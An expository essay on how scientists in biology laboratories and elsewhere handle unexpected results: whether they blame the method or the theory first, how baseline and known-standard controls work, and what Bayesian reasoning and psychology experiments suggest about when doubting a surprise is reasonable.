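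Scientists may also want to repeat an experiment without suspecting a particular fault. Repeating it the same way will catch a one-off slip, such as a mislabeled tube, but not a fault in the procedure itself, so it sometimes makes sense to switch methods. One scientist in Baker's study got results that didn't entirely fit his theory, so he tried a different technique, hoping to find support for it. When that failed too, he abandoned the theory. This was one of only two times in the four meetings that someone gave up a theory completely. More often, the theory was still vague enough to adjust. When the presenter who studied radiation found that his molecule protected one organ better than another, he changed his theory to allow for the difference.

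Of the three, only using a supposed fault as a reason to drop the result deserves to be called dismissal. The scientist says that the incubator was too warm and moves on, so she never learns whether she was right. This option is always available, as Duhem's argument implies. Baker was trying to measure this kind of dismissal when she counted cases of explaining away.

In the 2004 data, the scientists followed up at least 127 and perhaps as many as 154 of the 196 results they blamed on the method (65% to 79%), so they dropped at most about a third without checking them. The 88% figure is therefore not evidence that scientists dismiss most unexpected results. Some follow-ups tested a specific guess and others were plain repeats, but Fugelsang and colleagues don't count the two kinds separately.

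A guess can also turn into a dismissal without anyone deciding to dismiss the result. A scientist may leave the meeting intending to check the incubator, get busy with another experiment and never do it. Six months later, if asked about the strange result, she will say the incubator was too warm. Some of the 69 results that nobody followed up may have been dismissed this way.

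## How laboratories separate faults from discoveries

When an experiment fails, biologists rarely put it down to chance, according to Baker and Dunbar (1996) in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*. They assume that something specific went wrong during the run, and they design experiments that should reveal what it was. Psychologists, by contrast, have usually modeled error as random. Gorman's subjects, for example, believed that any answer they got had some chance of being wrong. If errors were purely random, a scientist who distrusted a result could only repeat the experiment and see what happened most often.

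Scientists get plenty of practice at separating faults from discoveries. Biologists commonly say that at least half of their experiments fail. Materials get contaminated, cells die when the growing conditions are slightly off, and equipment drifts out of calibration. Scientists in the laboratories that Baker and Dunbar studied often spent weeks or months getting a technique to work, and even then it could stop working.

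### Baseline and known-standard controls

Baker and Dunbar (2000), in *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery*, distinguish two types of control. A baseline control is identical to the main experiment except that one key ingredient is missing. For example, an immunologist who wants to know whether her antibody stops cells from sticking to an organ treats a second batch of cells the same way but leaves out the antibody. If those cells don't stick either, something else must be stopping them, such as the solution the antibody came in.

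In a known-standard control, the scientist applies the technique to material whose correct result she already knows. The immunologist could try her antibody on cells that she knows it blocks. If it doesn't block them, the antibody is probably bad or the dose too low.

A baseline control is most useful when the predicted effect appears, because it shows whether the supposed cause is responsible. If the effect is missing, researchers learn more from a known-standard control, which shows whether the technique could have produced or detected it. If the immunologist's treated cells stick to the organ after all, a baseline won't help her much, because she already expects untreated cells to stick. She needs the known standard to find out whether the antibody was working.

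Research on AIDS vaccines shows how a missing baseline can mislead researchers. Several laboratories had immunized macaques with inactivated SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, and most of the animals then resisted the live virus. *Recognizing the Human Potential*, in The Scientist, recounts that in 1991 James Stott's laboratory repeated the experiment and added a group the earlier studies lacked, monkeys that received only uninfected human cells of the kind used to grow the virus. Some of these monkeys also resisted infection, so at least part of the protection came from an immune reaction to human cells. A vaccine that works this way is of no use to humans. The technique had worked correctly, so a known-standard control would not have revealed the problem, and other laboratories had already repeated the result without exposing it.

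In transcripts of laboratory meetings, Baker and Dunbar found that scientists used baseline controls when testing a hypothesis and known-standard controls when worried about error. Undergraduate science students did the same when asked to design experiments for each purpose, so they evidently understood what each control was for. But the researchers had told them to deal with possible error, so the study doesn't show that students would consider error without being prompted.

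Some controls fit neither type neatly. In her thesis, Baker describes replacing the molecule under study with another from the same class. If both molecules cause the effect, the hypothesis may be too narrow, and the whole class may cause it.

### Ellen's missing control

The 1996 paper describes one discussion in an immunology laboratory at a Canadian university. A graduate student, whom Baker and Dunbar call Ellen, thought an enzyme was involved in a disease. To see which cells were involved, she was using in situ hybridization, which means putting a DNA probe on a slice of tissue and seeing where it sticks. She had formed her hypothesis many months earlier but had never got the technique to work.

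Ellen had been using chemically fixed tissue and now wanted to try fresh frozen tissue, along with several other changes. The head of the laboratory asked whether the experiment had a positive control, meaning a known standard that should give a signal. Ellen said she could use a cell line called TRX, but she wanted to concentrate on the tissue first. The head insisted on using both "induced" and "uninduced" TRX cells, because they already knew that the induced cells gave a signal and the uninduced cells didn't. The head said they needed at least this before they could interpret anything.

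Baker and Dunbar supply the reason, which the head didn't spell out. Suppose Ellen tests only her tissue and sees no signal. Her hypothesis might be wrong, or the technique might have failed again, and she couldn't tell which. The pair of controls that the head asked for would also protect her against the opposite mistake, a probe that sticks to everything:

| Induced cells | Uninduced cells | What Ellen could conclude |
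|---|---|---|
| Signal | No signal | The technique works on these cells, so she can start to interpret the tissue |
| No signal | No signal | The technique failed, so a blank tissue says nothing about the hypothesis |
| Signal | Signal | The probe sticks where it shouldn't, so a signal in the tissue means little |
| No signal | Signal | Someone may have swapped the samples |

Even the best outcome, in the first row, would not rule out every fault, because a control tests only the steps it shares with the main experiment. Ellen was changing how she prepared the tissue. If the TRX cells didn't go through the same preparation, they could give a perfect result even if the preparation had ruined her tissue.

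The controls also affect what it means for an experiment to "work". Another student, Monica, defended Ellen's plan by saying that you have to test a couple of different ways and then go with the one that works. If Ellen tested the methods only on her tissue, "works" would mean giving the signal she hoped for, and she might choose a faulty method. With the TRX cells, she can check whether each method gives the known answer before considering what its results mean for her hypothesis.

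The head also tried other ways to reduce the number of possible faults. The head asked which of Ellen's treatments was the standard one in the field and how often she had tried it. Fixed tissue was the head's preference, because it was easier to use and a laboratory the head admired had succeeded with it. The head also wanted Ellen to include a particular probe because everybody agreed that its target ought to be there. The probe would serve partly as a known standard for outsiders, who would want to see the familiar result before they believed a new one.

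Each experiment took about six weeks to produce a result, so Ellen couldn't wait for one to finish before planning the next. She decided to go ahead with the frozen tissue despite her colleagues' doubts, and to compare it with fixed tissue. The head complained that she would be working blindly for a while. Baker and Dunbar don't report whether she ran the TRX controls or how the experiments turned out.

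### When the control gives the surprise

Controls are useful only if scientists respond to unexpected control results. Baker's warning against neglecting surprises in control conditions applies most strongly to controls that check the method. If Ellen's induced cells gave no signal and she still took the blank tissue as evidence against her hypothesis, she might abandon an idea she had never tested.

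Baker and Dunbar argue that a surprise in a baseline control, by contrast, can alert scientists that their hypothesis is wrong and should encourage them to come up with another. For example, the monkeys that resisted SIV without first receiving any virus pointed to a different explanation of the protection.

Baker's count covers only new hypotheses about biological mechanisms, which are the right response to some surprising controls but not to others. If a scientist saw a known standard fail and replaced the antibody, he would have responded correctly, yet Baker would have recorded no new hypothesis. The seven of 11 surprises in controls that led to no new hypothesis may therefore include sensible repairs as well as neglected warnings.

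### Three ways to repeat an experiment

The three kinds of follow-up in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* can catch different faults, because a repeat can expose a fault only if the fault is absent the second time. The paper doesn't say which faults the scientists found, but the possibilities follow from what each kind of follow-up changes:

| Follow-up | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
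|---|---|---|
| Same method | A slip in one run, such as a mislabeled tube | Anything both runs share, such as a contaminated reagent |
| Modified method | A fault in the step that changed | A fault in a step that stayed the same |
| Similar controls in another experiment | A fault in the materials or handling of the first experiment | A fault that affects the whole laboratory, such as bad water |

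Scientists who repeat an experiment using the same written procedure may still change its conditions. They change almost nothing if they repeat it the next morning with the same bottles and animals from the same litter, but a good deal if they repeat it two months later with new reagents. If the unexpected result then disappears, they may not know which difference mattered.

Some researchers think that scientists should introduce such differences on purpose. In The Scientist's *Are lab standards harmful*, the animal researcher Hanno Würbel argues that if scientists could standardize an experiment perfectly, it would become a single case study. Someone comparing 16 treated mice with 16 untreated ones would normally use mice of the same age in identical cages. Würbel suggests using two ages and two types of cage, which gives four combinations with four treated and four untreated mice in each.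 This requires no extra animals. If the effect appears in all four combinations, it probably doesn't depend on the mice's age or type of cage. But with so few mice in each combination, a weak effect would be hard to see.

Changing the method can help most when the unexpected result persists. If immune cells turn up in an organ with one technique, and again with a second that uses different reagents, it becomes harder to blame either technique. If the second technique doesn't show the cells, the first may have shown cells that weren't there, or the second may have missed cells that were. The scientist then needs a known-standard control for the new technique, because without one both results are in doubt.

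The number of things Ellen changes at once also matters. If she had changed the tissue, the chemicals and the probe together and finally seen a signal, she wouldn't have known which change was responsible. Changing one thing at a time would have avoided this, but eight changes at six weeks each would have taken most of a year. Her plan to test several treatments side by side was a reasonable compromise, provided she kept them separate enough to compare.

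Checking similar controls in other experiments often takes less work than repeating the experiment, because somebody may already be running them. Suppose the immunologist's untreated cells unexpectedly fail to stick. If a colleague's untreated cells stick normally in a different experiment, the immunologist has reason to suspect her own batch of cells or how she handled it. If the colleague's cells also fail to stick, the two researchers may share a faulty incubator, or both may have found something real. This comparison is less exact than a repeat because the two experiments probably differ in other ways.

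### Questioning by colleagues

Colleagues can find a problem without running another experiment. The head of Ellen's laboratory hadn't seen any new data when the question about the positive control came up. Baker and Dunbar explain that scientists know which parts a given type of experiment needs, such as a technique, a type of tissue, reagents and controls. When a presenter leaves one out, her colleagues notice and ask. They can also draw on past problems. In the meetings Dunbar analyzed, scientists recalled a specific case in 31 of the 40 analogies they drew within the same organism, and 22 of those cases were earlier experiments in their own laboratory.

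A presenter can draw the wrong conclusion even from sound data. At the talk in the HIV laboratory, colleagues changed or discarded seven of the postdoc's 11 inferences. Dunbar thinks this matters because people working alone have great difficulty thinking of other conclusions the same data would support. Colleagues with slightly different knowledge can supply them.

He reports that this kind of challenge happened in all the laboratories, though he gives figures only for the HIV laboratory. There, 30% of the inferences were shared, meaning that different people supplied the premises, and 12% involved more than two people. So the scientists built arguments together as well as criticizing each other's.

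This seems to conflict with experiments on brainstorming, in which groups asked to produce new ideas do no better than individuals. Dunbar's explanation is that psychologists usually put strangers together and give them an arbitrary problem, while members of a laboratory share goals and background knowledge but each know something the others don't. He proposed testing this with real groups working on real problems.

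Dunbar's figures don't show that the group's changes were improvements. He doesn't say which of the 11 inferences turned out to be correct, so the postdoc may have been right about some that his colleagues changed. Colleagues may also share the presenter's mistaken assumptions, as they did at first in the immunology meeting where Dunbar taped a discovery.

### Immune cells in the heart and the joints

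The postdoc who presented at that meeting was studying autoimmune diseases in hamsters. In one condition of his experiment, immune cells caused heart disease, and in the other, different immune cells caused joint disease. Such cells normally can't enter the heart or the joints. Researchers had previously found only the heart-disease cells in the heart and only the joint-disease cells in the joints, so he was surprised to find both types in both places.

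The director asked how this had happened, and the postdoc said he didn't know. The director then asked what the two types of cell had in common that let them into the heart. The postdoc thought of some experiments by another member of the laboratory and suggested a chemical property that both types might share. The director and other postdocs built on this until they had an explanation, but it didn't fit some of the other findings, so they tried again.

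In the second round they gave up the assumption that a single mechanism both lets the cells into an organ and starts the disease. With two separate mechanisms, cells could be present in an organ without causing disease there. They worked out what the two mechanisms might be, and one postdoc applied the idea to the related human disease. After adjusting the model to fit, they realized it could apply to whole classes of autoimmune disease, and everyone shouted in excitement.

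Dunbar doesn't say whether anyone suggested a fault in the method, or why nobody settled for that explanation. The pattern of results would have ruled out some faults. If someone had swapped the labels, each type of cell would have appeared only in the wrong place, and if the cells had died, they probably wouldn't have reached either place. But a mix-up that contaminated both samples, or a test that failed to distinguish the two types, could have produced the same result. The postdoc may have checked for such faults before the meeting and so had less reason to discuss them.

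The director may also have steered the group with the second question, because it presupposed that the cells had really entered the heart. The postdoc could answer it from what he already knew, and Baker noticed in her meetings that people theorized readily about surprises they could make sense of. If nobody could have suggested how the cells got in, the group might have examined the method instead.

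In Dunbar's account, the group's methods came up only at the end, when a postdoc compared them with a rival laboratory's to explain why the rivals had missed the discovery. The comparison could also have been a reason for doubt, because when a result appears with only one laboratory's methods, those methods may be better or they may be producing the result. Dunbar doesn't describe any experiment that decided between these possibilities. He also chose this meeting because it ended in a discovery, so it can't show how often groups are right when they don't consider whether their methods produced the result.

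Baker's thesis may contain a fuller record of the same discussion. She prints an exchange about immune cells in the brain that comes from the same laboratory and closely resembles Dunbar's story. Dunbar disguised the biology, so his "heart" could stand for "brain", although neither he nor Baker says so. If both describe the same meeting, someone did suggest a fault, a possible mutation in the animal. In that case, the group developed its theory without first ruling out the mutation and left the postdoc to test for it later.

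## Whether doubting an unexpected result first is reasonable

Scientists begin by blaming the method for nearly nine in ten unexpected results. There is a simple defense of this practice, even though they may seem to be protecting their theories. Experiments often fail, and a failed experiment often gives a surprising result, so a surprise is evidence that the experiment failed. If that is right, a scientist should check her equipment, such as the incubator, before she changes her theory.

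In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang and colleagues defend the scientists in roughly this way, adding that anyone who revised a theory after every contrary result would never form a firm view of anything. Gorman (1994) gives the example of the physicist Kaufmann, whose measurements appeared to refute Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein was untroubled and called for a replication, and Kaufmann's result later turned out to be an error. This single case proves little, and people retell it because Einstein was right.

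### How often experiments fail

The evidence that experiments often fail comes mostly from scientists' own impressions. In interviews with Fugelsang and colleagues, the scientists justified blaming the method by citing the high base rate of error, the share of all experiments that are faulty, whatever their result. The paper gives no figure for this rate and doesn't say how many of the scientists offered this reason. Baker and Dunbar reported that biologists commonly say at least half of their experiments fail, but that figure isn't based on a count.

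The saying may also come partly from the habit it is supposed to justify. In the 2004 study, the scientists at first blamed the method for 196 of the 417 results, or 47%. A biologist who remembered every such result as a failure would believe that about half of her experiments fail, even if many of the surprises were real. But she would also overlook any faulty experiment that happened to give the result she predicted, so her estimate could be too high or too low.

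In the same study, scientists followed up 154 unexpected results, and 70 (45%) did not recur. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how often such doubt is justified, and it suggests that errors were common in either the first run or the follow-up. But the study has no comparable figure for expected results, so it doesn't show how often results in general fail to recur.

### What a faulty experiment tends to show

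A high failure rate alone doesn't justify doubting an unexpected result first. A surprise is evidence of a fault only if faulty experiments give surprises more often than sound ones do, and this depends on the prediction.

Many common faults will surprise a scientist who predicted an effect, but can seem to confirm a prediction of no effect. Suppose the immunologist predicts that her antibody will stop cells from sticking to an organ. If the antibody is dead or the dose is too low, the cells will stick, and she will be surprised. But if she tests a second antibody, against a molecule that she thinks has nothing to do with sticking, she will predict no difference, and a dead antibody will give her that result.

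Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a surprise should change her mind. Suppose that her prediction has an 80% chance of being true and that 30% of runs are faulty. A sound run always shows the truth, while a faulty run is like a coin toss, giving the expected and the unexpected result equally often. In 1,000 experiments of this kind, the results would on average be:

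| | Expected result | Unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound run, prediction true | 560 | 0 |
| Sound run, prediction false | 0 | 140 |
| Faulty run, prediction true | 120 | 120 |
| Faulty run, prediction false | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 710 | 290 |

Of the 290 unexpected results, 150 come from faulty runs. One unexpected result therefore raises the chance of a fault from 30% to 52% (150/290), so a scientist who gets one is right to suspect the experiment.

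But the chance that her prediction is false has risen even more, from 20% to 59% (170/290). The two figures add up to more than 100% because in 30 of the cases both the run is faulty and the prediction is false. In this example, the experiment probably went wrong and the prediction is probably false too, so she can't infer that her prediction is fine from the fact that the experiment probably went wrong.

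Of the 710 expected results, 150 (21%) also come from faulty runs. That is lower than the 52% for unexpected results, which gives her a reason to check surprises first, but it is too high to justify never checking expected results.

How strongly she should suspect a fault depends on how confident she was to begin with:

| Chance that the prediction is true, before the result | Chance of a fault after a surprise | Chance that the prediction is true after a surprise |
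|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 52% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% |

If she is 50% confident in her prediction, a surprise is no evidence of a fault, because sound and faulty runs contradict the prediction equally often. If she is 95% confident, a fault is by far the most likely explanation, and she can reasonably keep believing her prediction. Even then, she should be less sure of it than before, so in this example the defense never justifies ignoring a surprise completely, though it can justify changing her mind only a little.

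### What a second surprise adds

If the immunologist repeats the experiment and gets the unexpected result again, how much she learns depends on whether the two runs could have gone wrong for the same reason. Suppose a fault in one run makes a fault in the other no more likely. Then the chance that her prediction is false rises from 59% to 89%, and the chance that her first run was faulty falls from 52% to 27%. She should now take the result seriously as a finding about cells. If the second run gives the expected result instead, there is an 84% chance that the first run was faulty, and her confidence in the prediction returns to its original 80%.

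Now suppose any fault in the first run was repeated in the second, as it would be if she used the same dead antibody in both. The second run was then bound to give the same result, so the chance that her prediction is false stays at 59%.

Most real repeats fall between these extremes, because they remove some possible faults and keep others. A scientist who treats such a repeat as independent may think the figure is 89% when it is much closer to 59%.

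### Whether the example fits real laboratories

The numbers in the example are invented, and the 29% of results that are unexpected is well below the 53% found in the 2004 count. If faulty runs were like coin tosses, sound experiments would have to contradict the scientists' predictions more than half the time to produce that 53%. A surprise would then be slightly less likely than an expected result to come from a faulty run, and this defense of doubting surprises first would fail.

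Doubting an unexpected result first can be reasonable if faults mostly produce surprises, as they do when scientists predict an effect and an inactive reagent prevents it. If half of all runs were faulty, nine in ten faulty runs gave the unexpected result, and 84% of predictions were true, then 53% of results would be unexpected, as in the 2004 count. Faulty runs would produce 85% of those unexpected results, which is close to the 88% that the scientists first blamed on the method.

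The match shows that their habit could have been reasonable, even at that rate. It isn't evidence that they were right, because the three assumptions were chosen to produce the match. To find out whether the habit was reasonable, someone would have to measure how often the experiments were faulty and how often a faulty one gave an unexpected result.

### Students and the red pill

Fugelsang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to see whether students would treat contrary data as the scientists had. They showed 32 participants, aged 21 on average, records of patients who took a red or blue pill and then felt happy or neutral. The participants rated how likely it was that the red pill caused the happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

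Participants first read a theory of how the red pill worked. In the plausible version, it was an antidepressant that left more of a mood-related chemical, such as serotonin, available in the brain. In the implausible version, it stopped certain bacteria from multiplying, and the text said these bacteria had no direct link to happiness. In the neutral version, nobody knew what was in the pill.

The data were either strong or weak. In the strong data, the share of patients who felt happy was 70 percentage points higher with the red pill than with the blue one, and in the weak data it was 30 points higher. Each participant saw all six combinations of theory and data, with 40 patients in each, and gave a rating after every ten patients. The strong data contradicted the theory that the pill acted only on bacteria, and the weak data contradicted the theory that it was an antidepressant.

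The data influenced participants' ratings less when the theory was implausible. The average rating was higher with strong data than with weak data by 2.03 points for the antidepressant, 1.67 for the unknown pill and 1.27 for the antibacterial one. This interaction between theory and data was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. The researchers concluded that participants discounted the unexpected effect at first but accepted it once they had seen enough evidence of it.

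The evidence for that change is weaker than it sounds. An interaction can be significant after 30 patients and not after 40 even if its size has barely changed. The paper doesn't report the right test, which is whether the interaction itself depended on the number of patients. It does report that the difference between strong and weak data grew with the number of patients for the antibacterial pill but not for the others, which gives the change some support. The theory also still mattered after 40 patients, when participants rated the same kind of data differently depending on what they had read about the pill.

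Participants lowered their ratings after only a few patients when they expected the pill to work and the data were weak, but they needed many more patients to be convinced when they expected it not to work and the data were strong. The researchers had no firm explanation and suggested that people may hold some beliefs with more conviction than others, regardless of how plausible those beliefs are.

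Later experiments offer a partial clue. In *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence*, Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder asked people to judge plausible causes of car accidents, such as severed brake lines, or implausible ones, such as leather seats. People judging an implausible cause gave less weight to the cases where it was present. When they could choose which cases to see, they asked more often about those where it was absent, such as cars without leather seats. They may have been looking for the real cause elsewhere. If people judging the red pill did the same, strong data about it would have impressed them less. However, the full results didn't fit the leading models of rational causal judgment or the explanation that Goedert and colleagues had proposed.

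The students are only loosely comparable to working scientists. They never had to decide whether an experiment had gone wrong. The researchers interpreted their low ratings as doubt about the data, but nobody asked the students whether they suspected the method. The students had also learned the theory a minute earlier and had nothing at stake in it.

The biggest difference is that the students' repeat was ten more patients from the same study, while the scientists' was another experiment. With only ten patients, it makes sense to wait for more, because a large difference could be luck. But extra patients can't reveal a fault that affects the whole study, such as swapped pill labels, which would make the results just as wrong after 40 patients as after ten.

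### When the possibility of error protects a wrong idea

Gorman (1986), in *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, found that people who know about errors often don't use that knowledge well, which makes the base-rate defense less reassuring. In his experiment, groups of four tried to discover two related rules by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. He told them that between 0% and 20% of the answers might be wrong, though none were.

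In an earlier study with the same rules and no mention of error, groups told to try to disprove their guesses did significantly better than the others. That advantage disappeared in the later study. About 60% of the time, groups protected their hypotheses by classifying contrary results as errors. About 40% of the time, they correctly recognized that there were no errors, but repeating tests to check this had left them too little time to test their hypotheses properly. The few groups that succeeded tried to disprove their ideas and also repeated their tests.

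Suspecting an error wasn't unreasonable in itself. Suppose a group is 80% sure of its guess, the guess predicts a "yes", and a wrong guess would lead to a "no". If 20% of answers are wrong, a single "no" should lower the group's confidence to 50%, so the answer and the guess are equally likely to be wrong. The mistake is to treat the question as settled at that point. A second "no" should lower it to 20%, and in this task another test was easy to run.

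Penner and Klahr (1996), in *When to trust the data*, raised a different objection to Gorman's conclusion. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, which Gorman used in later work, the rule is so broad that most of the triples people propose fit it. "No" answers are therefore rare, and people who have heard that errors are rare may simply assume that the "no" answers are the errors. That assumption may even be reasonable. If nine in ten proposed triples fit the rule and 20% of answers are wrong, 69% of the "no" answers are errors, compared with 3% of the "yes" answers.

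Penner and Klahr gave 120 students either a broad rule or a narrow one that produced a more even mix of answers. Half of the students got false answers on 20% of their trials and could mark the answers they suspected. Among those with the broad rule, 64% of the marked answers contradicted the student's hypothesis. With the narrow rule the figure was 48%, so the bias against contradictory answers seemed to disappear. But in a second experiment, which used only the narrow rule, the figure was 66%. Penner and Klahr concluded that people vary widely in how they decide what is an error. Their results suggest that the task accounts for some of the apparent bias, but not all of it.

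Repeating a test is the obvious remedy for a possible error, and Gorman (1989) examined how well it works in four further experiments, reported in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*. When tests were easy to run, people who thought errors were possible coped by proposing more triples. When he limited the number of tests and made each answer depend on earlier ones, they solved the problem less often than people who had heard nothing about errors.

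Real errors did far more damage. According to Gorman's later review, only 13% of participants found the rule when 20% of the answers were wrong, compared with 79% of those who only believed that errors were possible. The participants facing real errors kept repeating their tests but couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Gorman pointed out that scientists have other ways to deal with error, such as refining their procedures. The immunologist can test her antibody, but the participants had no way to examine the experiment and find out what had gone wrong.

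### Judging the method by its result

Scientists also use their beliefs to judge other people's experiments. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave research reports to advanced science graduate students and to practicing scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated a report as better research when its result agreed with what they already believed.

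The controversy was about extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. Each received a description of an invented experiment in which one person tries to send information to another by telepathy. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the design, such as how well the experimenters separated the sender from the receiver. Both groups favored the results that suited them, the skeptics perhaps slightly more. In their written comments, respondents did not criticize the well-designed experiments significantly less than the poorly designed ones.

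Koehler's Bayesian analysis suggested that the scientists' ratings might be defensible, although he also gave arguments against having scientists judge evidence in this way. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise holds that some biases in judging research don't break the rules of good reasoning.

The worked example shows why a skeptic might have a point. If he has good grounds for being 95% sure that telepathy doesn't exist, an experiment that appears to demonstrate it probably has a fault. No report describes everything that happened, and the receiver may have overheard something. This is a reason to suspect a fault the report doesn't mention, but not to think worse of the procedures it does describe, because a good method of randomization is equally good whatever the result. He also needs grounds for his 95% that are independent of the study.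 If the figure only reflects his dislike of the idea, so will the low opinion of the experiment that he reaches by applying Bayes' rule.

A more serious problem arises when someone uses a belief to dismiss a result and then claims that the remaining results support that belief. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* that people do this with mixed evidence on social issues. They studied 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. In their view, people tend to accept evidence for their own side at face value and criticize evidence for the other, so both sides can come away from the same studies more convinced than before.

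The immunologist could make this mistake with two results. She begins 80% sure of her prediction, then gets one expected result and one unexpected result from independent runs. By Bayes' rule, the two results cancel out, so she should still be 80% sure. Suppose she decides that the unexpected result was a fault, since her prediction is probably true, and leaves it out. Counting only the expected result, she becomes 96% sure. The extra confidence comes from using her original belief twice, first as part of her starting point and then as a reason to discard the evidence against it.

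A scientist can legitimately leave out an unexpected result only if she has evidence of a fault that doesn't depend on the result being unwelcome. If an antibody unexpectedly fails to block cells, for example, she might find that it also fails on cells it is known to block. Even then, she would have checked only the run whose result she didn't want.

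## What studies of other scientists found

Scientists in three biology laboratories blamed the method first for 88% of unexpected results, but this may reflect those laboratories more than science in general. Researchers who watched astronomers, physicists, botanists and students found, as Dunbar did, that people pay attention to surprises. But they didn't sort first explanations into method and theory as Fugelsang and colleagues did, so their work only indirectly tests whether scientists tend to blame the method first.

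### Astronomers and a physicist at their screens

In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton adapted Dunbar's in vivo method to scientists analyzing their own data outside meetings. They videotaped two astronomers working together for 53 minutes and a physicist working alone for 15 minutes. The astronomers talked to each other as usual, and the physicist had learned to think aloud.

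The astronomers wanted to know how gas moves in a ring-shaped galaxy, and they had to infer this from flat, noisy images. The physicist had built a computer model of what happens when a laser strikes a small pellet, and he was looking through its output before comparing it with a colleague's experiments.

The researchers listed every feature of the data that the scientists remarked on and classified each one as anomalous or expected. They then counted how often the scientists mentioned each feature again, both while looking at the same image and after moving on to other images.

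| | Astronomers | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Features remarked on | 27 | 9 |
| – anomalous | 9 | 4 |
| – expected | 13 | 4 |
| – not classified | 5 | 1 |
| Further mentions per anomaly, same image | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Further mentions per expected feature, same image | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Further mentions per anomaly, later images | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Further mentions per expected feature, later images | 0.6 | 5.2 |

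The figures depend on how researchers divide the recordings. In an earlier paper, *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, Trickett, Trafton and colleagues divided the same sessions by topic instead of by image. By that count, the physicist returned to each anomaly 3.0 times rather than 5.0, which was still more than twice as often as he returned to expected features.

The method of classification may also have exaggerated the difference. The coders treated a feature as anomalous if, among other signs, a scientist questioned it, and a scientist who questions a feature has already started to discuss it. If a scientist noticed something odd but didn't mention it, the coders couldn't count it. The study therefore shows that these three people pursued the surprises they mentioned, but not how many they ignored.

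The astronomers found some of the surprises hard to set aside. In one case, they noticed a patch with plenty of gas where no stars seemed to be forming. They proposed two explanations, adjusted the contrast, made two new images and rejected a third explanation. One of them said they couldn't ignore it, and the other agreed but suggested they "gloss over it". They moved on, but kept returning to the patch over the next 20 minutes or so and thought of four more explanations.

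Most anomalies drew a hypothesis within the next ten remarks, while expected features rarely did. However, Trickett and colleagues counted every explanation as a hypothesis, whether it concerned the galaxy or the way someone had observed it. Their published examples include both kinds:

| What puzzled the scientists | What they suggested | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lines showing the gas's velocity dipped in one place | The gas was streaming there | Theory |
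| Part of the ring seemed to have no hydrogen | The observations covered too narrow a range of velocities | Method |
| One pattern in the pellet grew faster than it should have | Two other patterns had combined to drive it | Theory |
| A predicted peak was missing from the plot | The peak was too small to see at that scale | Method |

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the even split doesn't estimate how often each kind came first. But the astronomers' suggestion about streaming gas shows that even people who distrust their data don't always look first for a problem with the method. The astronomers called one telescope a "piece of garbage" and told the researchers that noise was a constant problem. These scientists investigated anomalies whatever they thought of the data, although Trickett's team had thought that scientists might take an anomaly seriously only if they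 were sure it was real.

The same paper compares the astronomers with botanists whom Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi studied in 2000. The botanists had to work out what category a set of plants belonged to, and the researchers slipped in a "rogue" plant that didn't fit the category the botanists had in mind. The botanists paid attention to the rogue and typically searched their knowledge of plants for another category that could include it, which led them to look at features they had not yet considered. The astronomers relied less on theory at this stage and looked for evidence in the image.

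Trickett's team suggested two reasons for the difference. The botanists only had to classify the plants, whereas the astronomers were trying to explain a whole galaxy. The botanists may also have found out at once whether a guess was right, while the astronomers had nobody to tell them. The botanists had little opportunity to blame the method, because the researchers had given them the specimens and they had no procedure of their own to suspect.

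### Seven responses to contrary data

A scientist can discuss a surprise at length and still refuse to believe it. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, based the list of seven responses that Baker used on the history of science and on studies of students. The immunologist whose treated cells stuck to the organ after all could respond in any of these ways:

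| Response | What the immunologist might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Start the next experiment without mentioning the result |
| Reject the data | Say that the antibody must have been dead |
| Exclude the data | Say that her theory was never about this organ |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Admit she can't explain the result yet, but expect that her theory eventually will |
| Reinterpret the data | Say that the cells were sticking to each other and not to the organ |
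| Change part of the theory | Keep her molecule as the main means of attachment and add a second, weaker one |
| Change the theory | Give up the idea that this molecule attaches the cells |

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out, and argued that a meteor or comet had caused the extinction. Alvarez later attended a conference on mass extinctions at which, according to a physicist whom Chinn and Brewer cite, the paleontologists never mentioned iridium.

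People who reject data, unlike those who ignore them, give a reason. Many of Galileo's contemporaries blamed the telescope for what he saw through it. Alfred Wegener's opponents attributed the matching coastlines of Africa and South America to chance, and Lord Kelvin apparently thought at first that X-rays were a hoax. Such cases show that scientists sometimes respond in these ways, but not how often they do.

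The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, reckoned that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great discovery would be right 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, that scientist would be dismissing a real great discovery. The rule also concerns other people's claims, whereas a scientist who gets an unexpected result of her own can usually go back and check it.

The list does not include checking, so many of the method explanations in the 2004 study are hard to place. For example, an immunologist who suspects that her antibody is faulty and tests it the next day has neither accepted nor rejected the result.

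Baker reported that the immunologists she studied rarely ignored, rejected or reinterpreted data. She thought they had better options than the subjects of psychology experiments, who usually had a complete hypothesis and could only keep it or drop it. The immunologists could change their technique, adjust their theory, or switch to a new line of research if a surprise undermined an assumption on which the whole project depended.

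Baker also thought that the earlier experimenters had set too strict a standard. They concluded that subjects had ignored contrary data unless they immediately gave up their hypothesis. She pointed out that her scientists would have "ignored" many of their surprises too by that standard, although they talked about nearly all of them.

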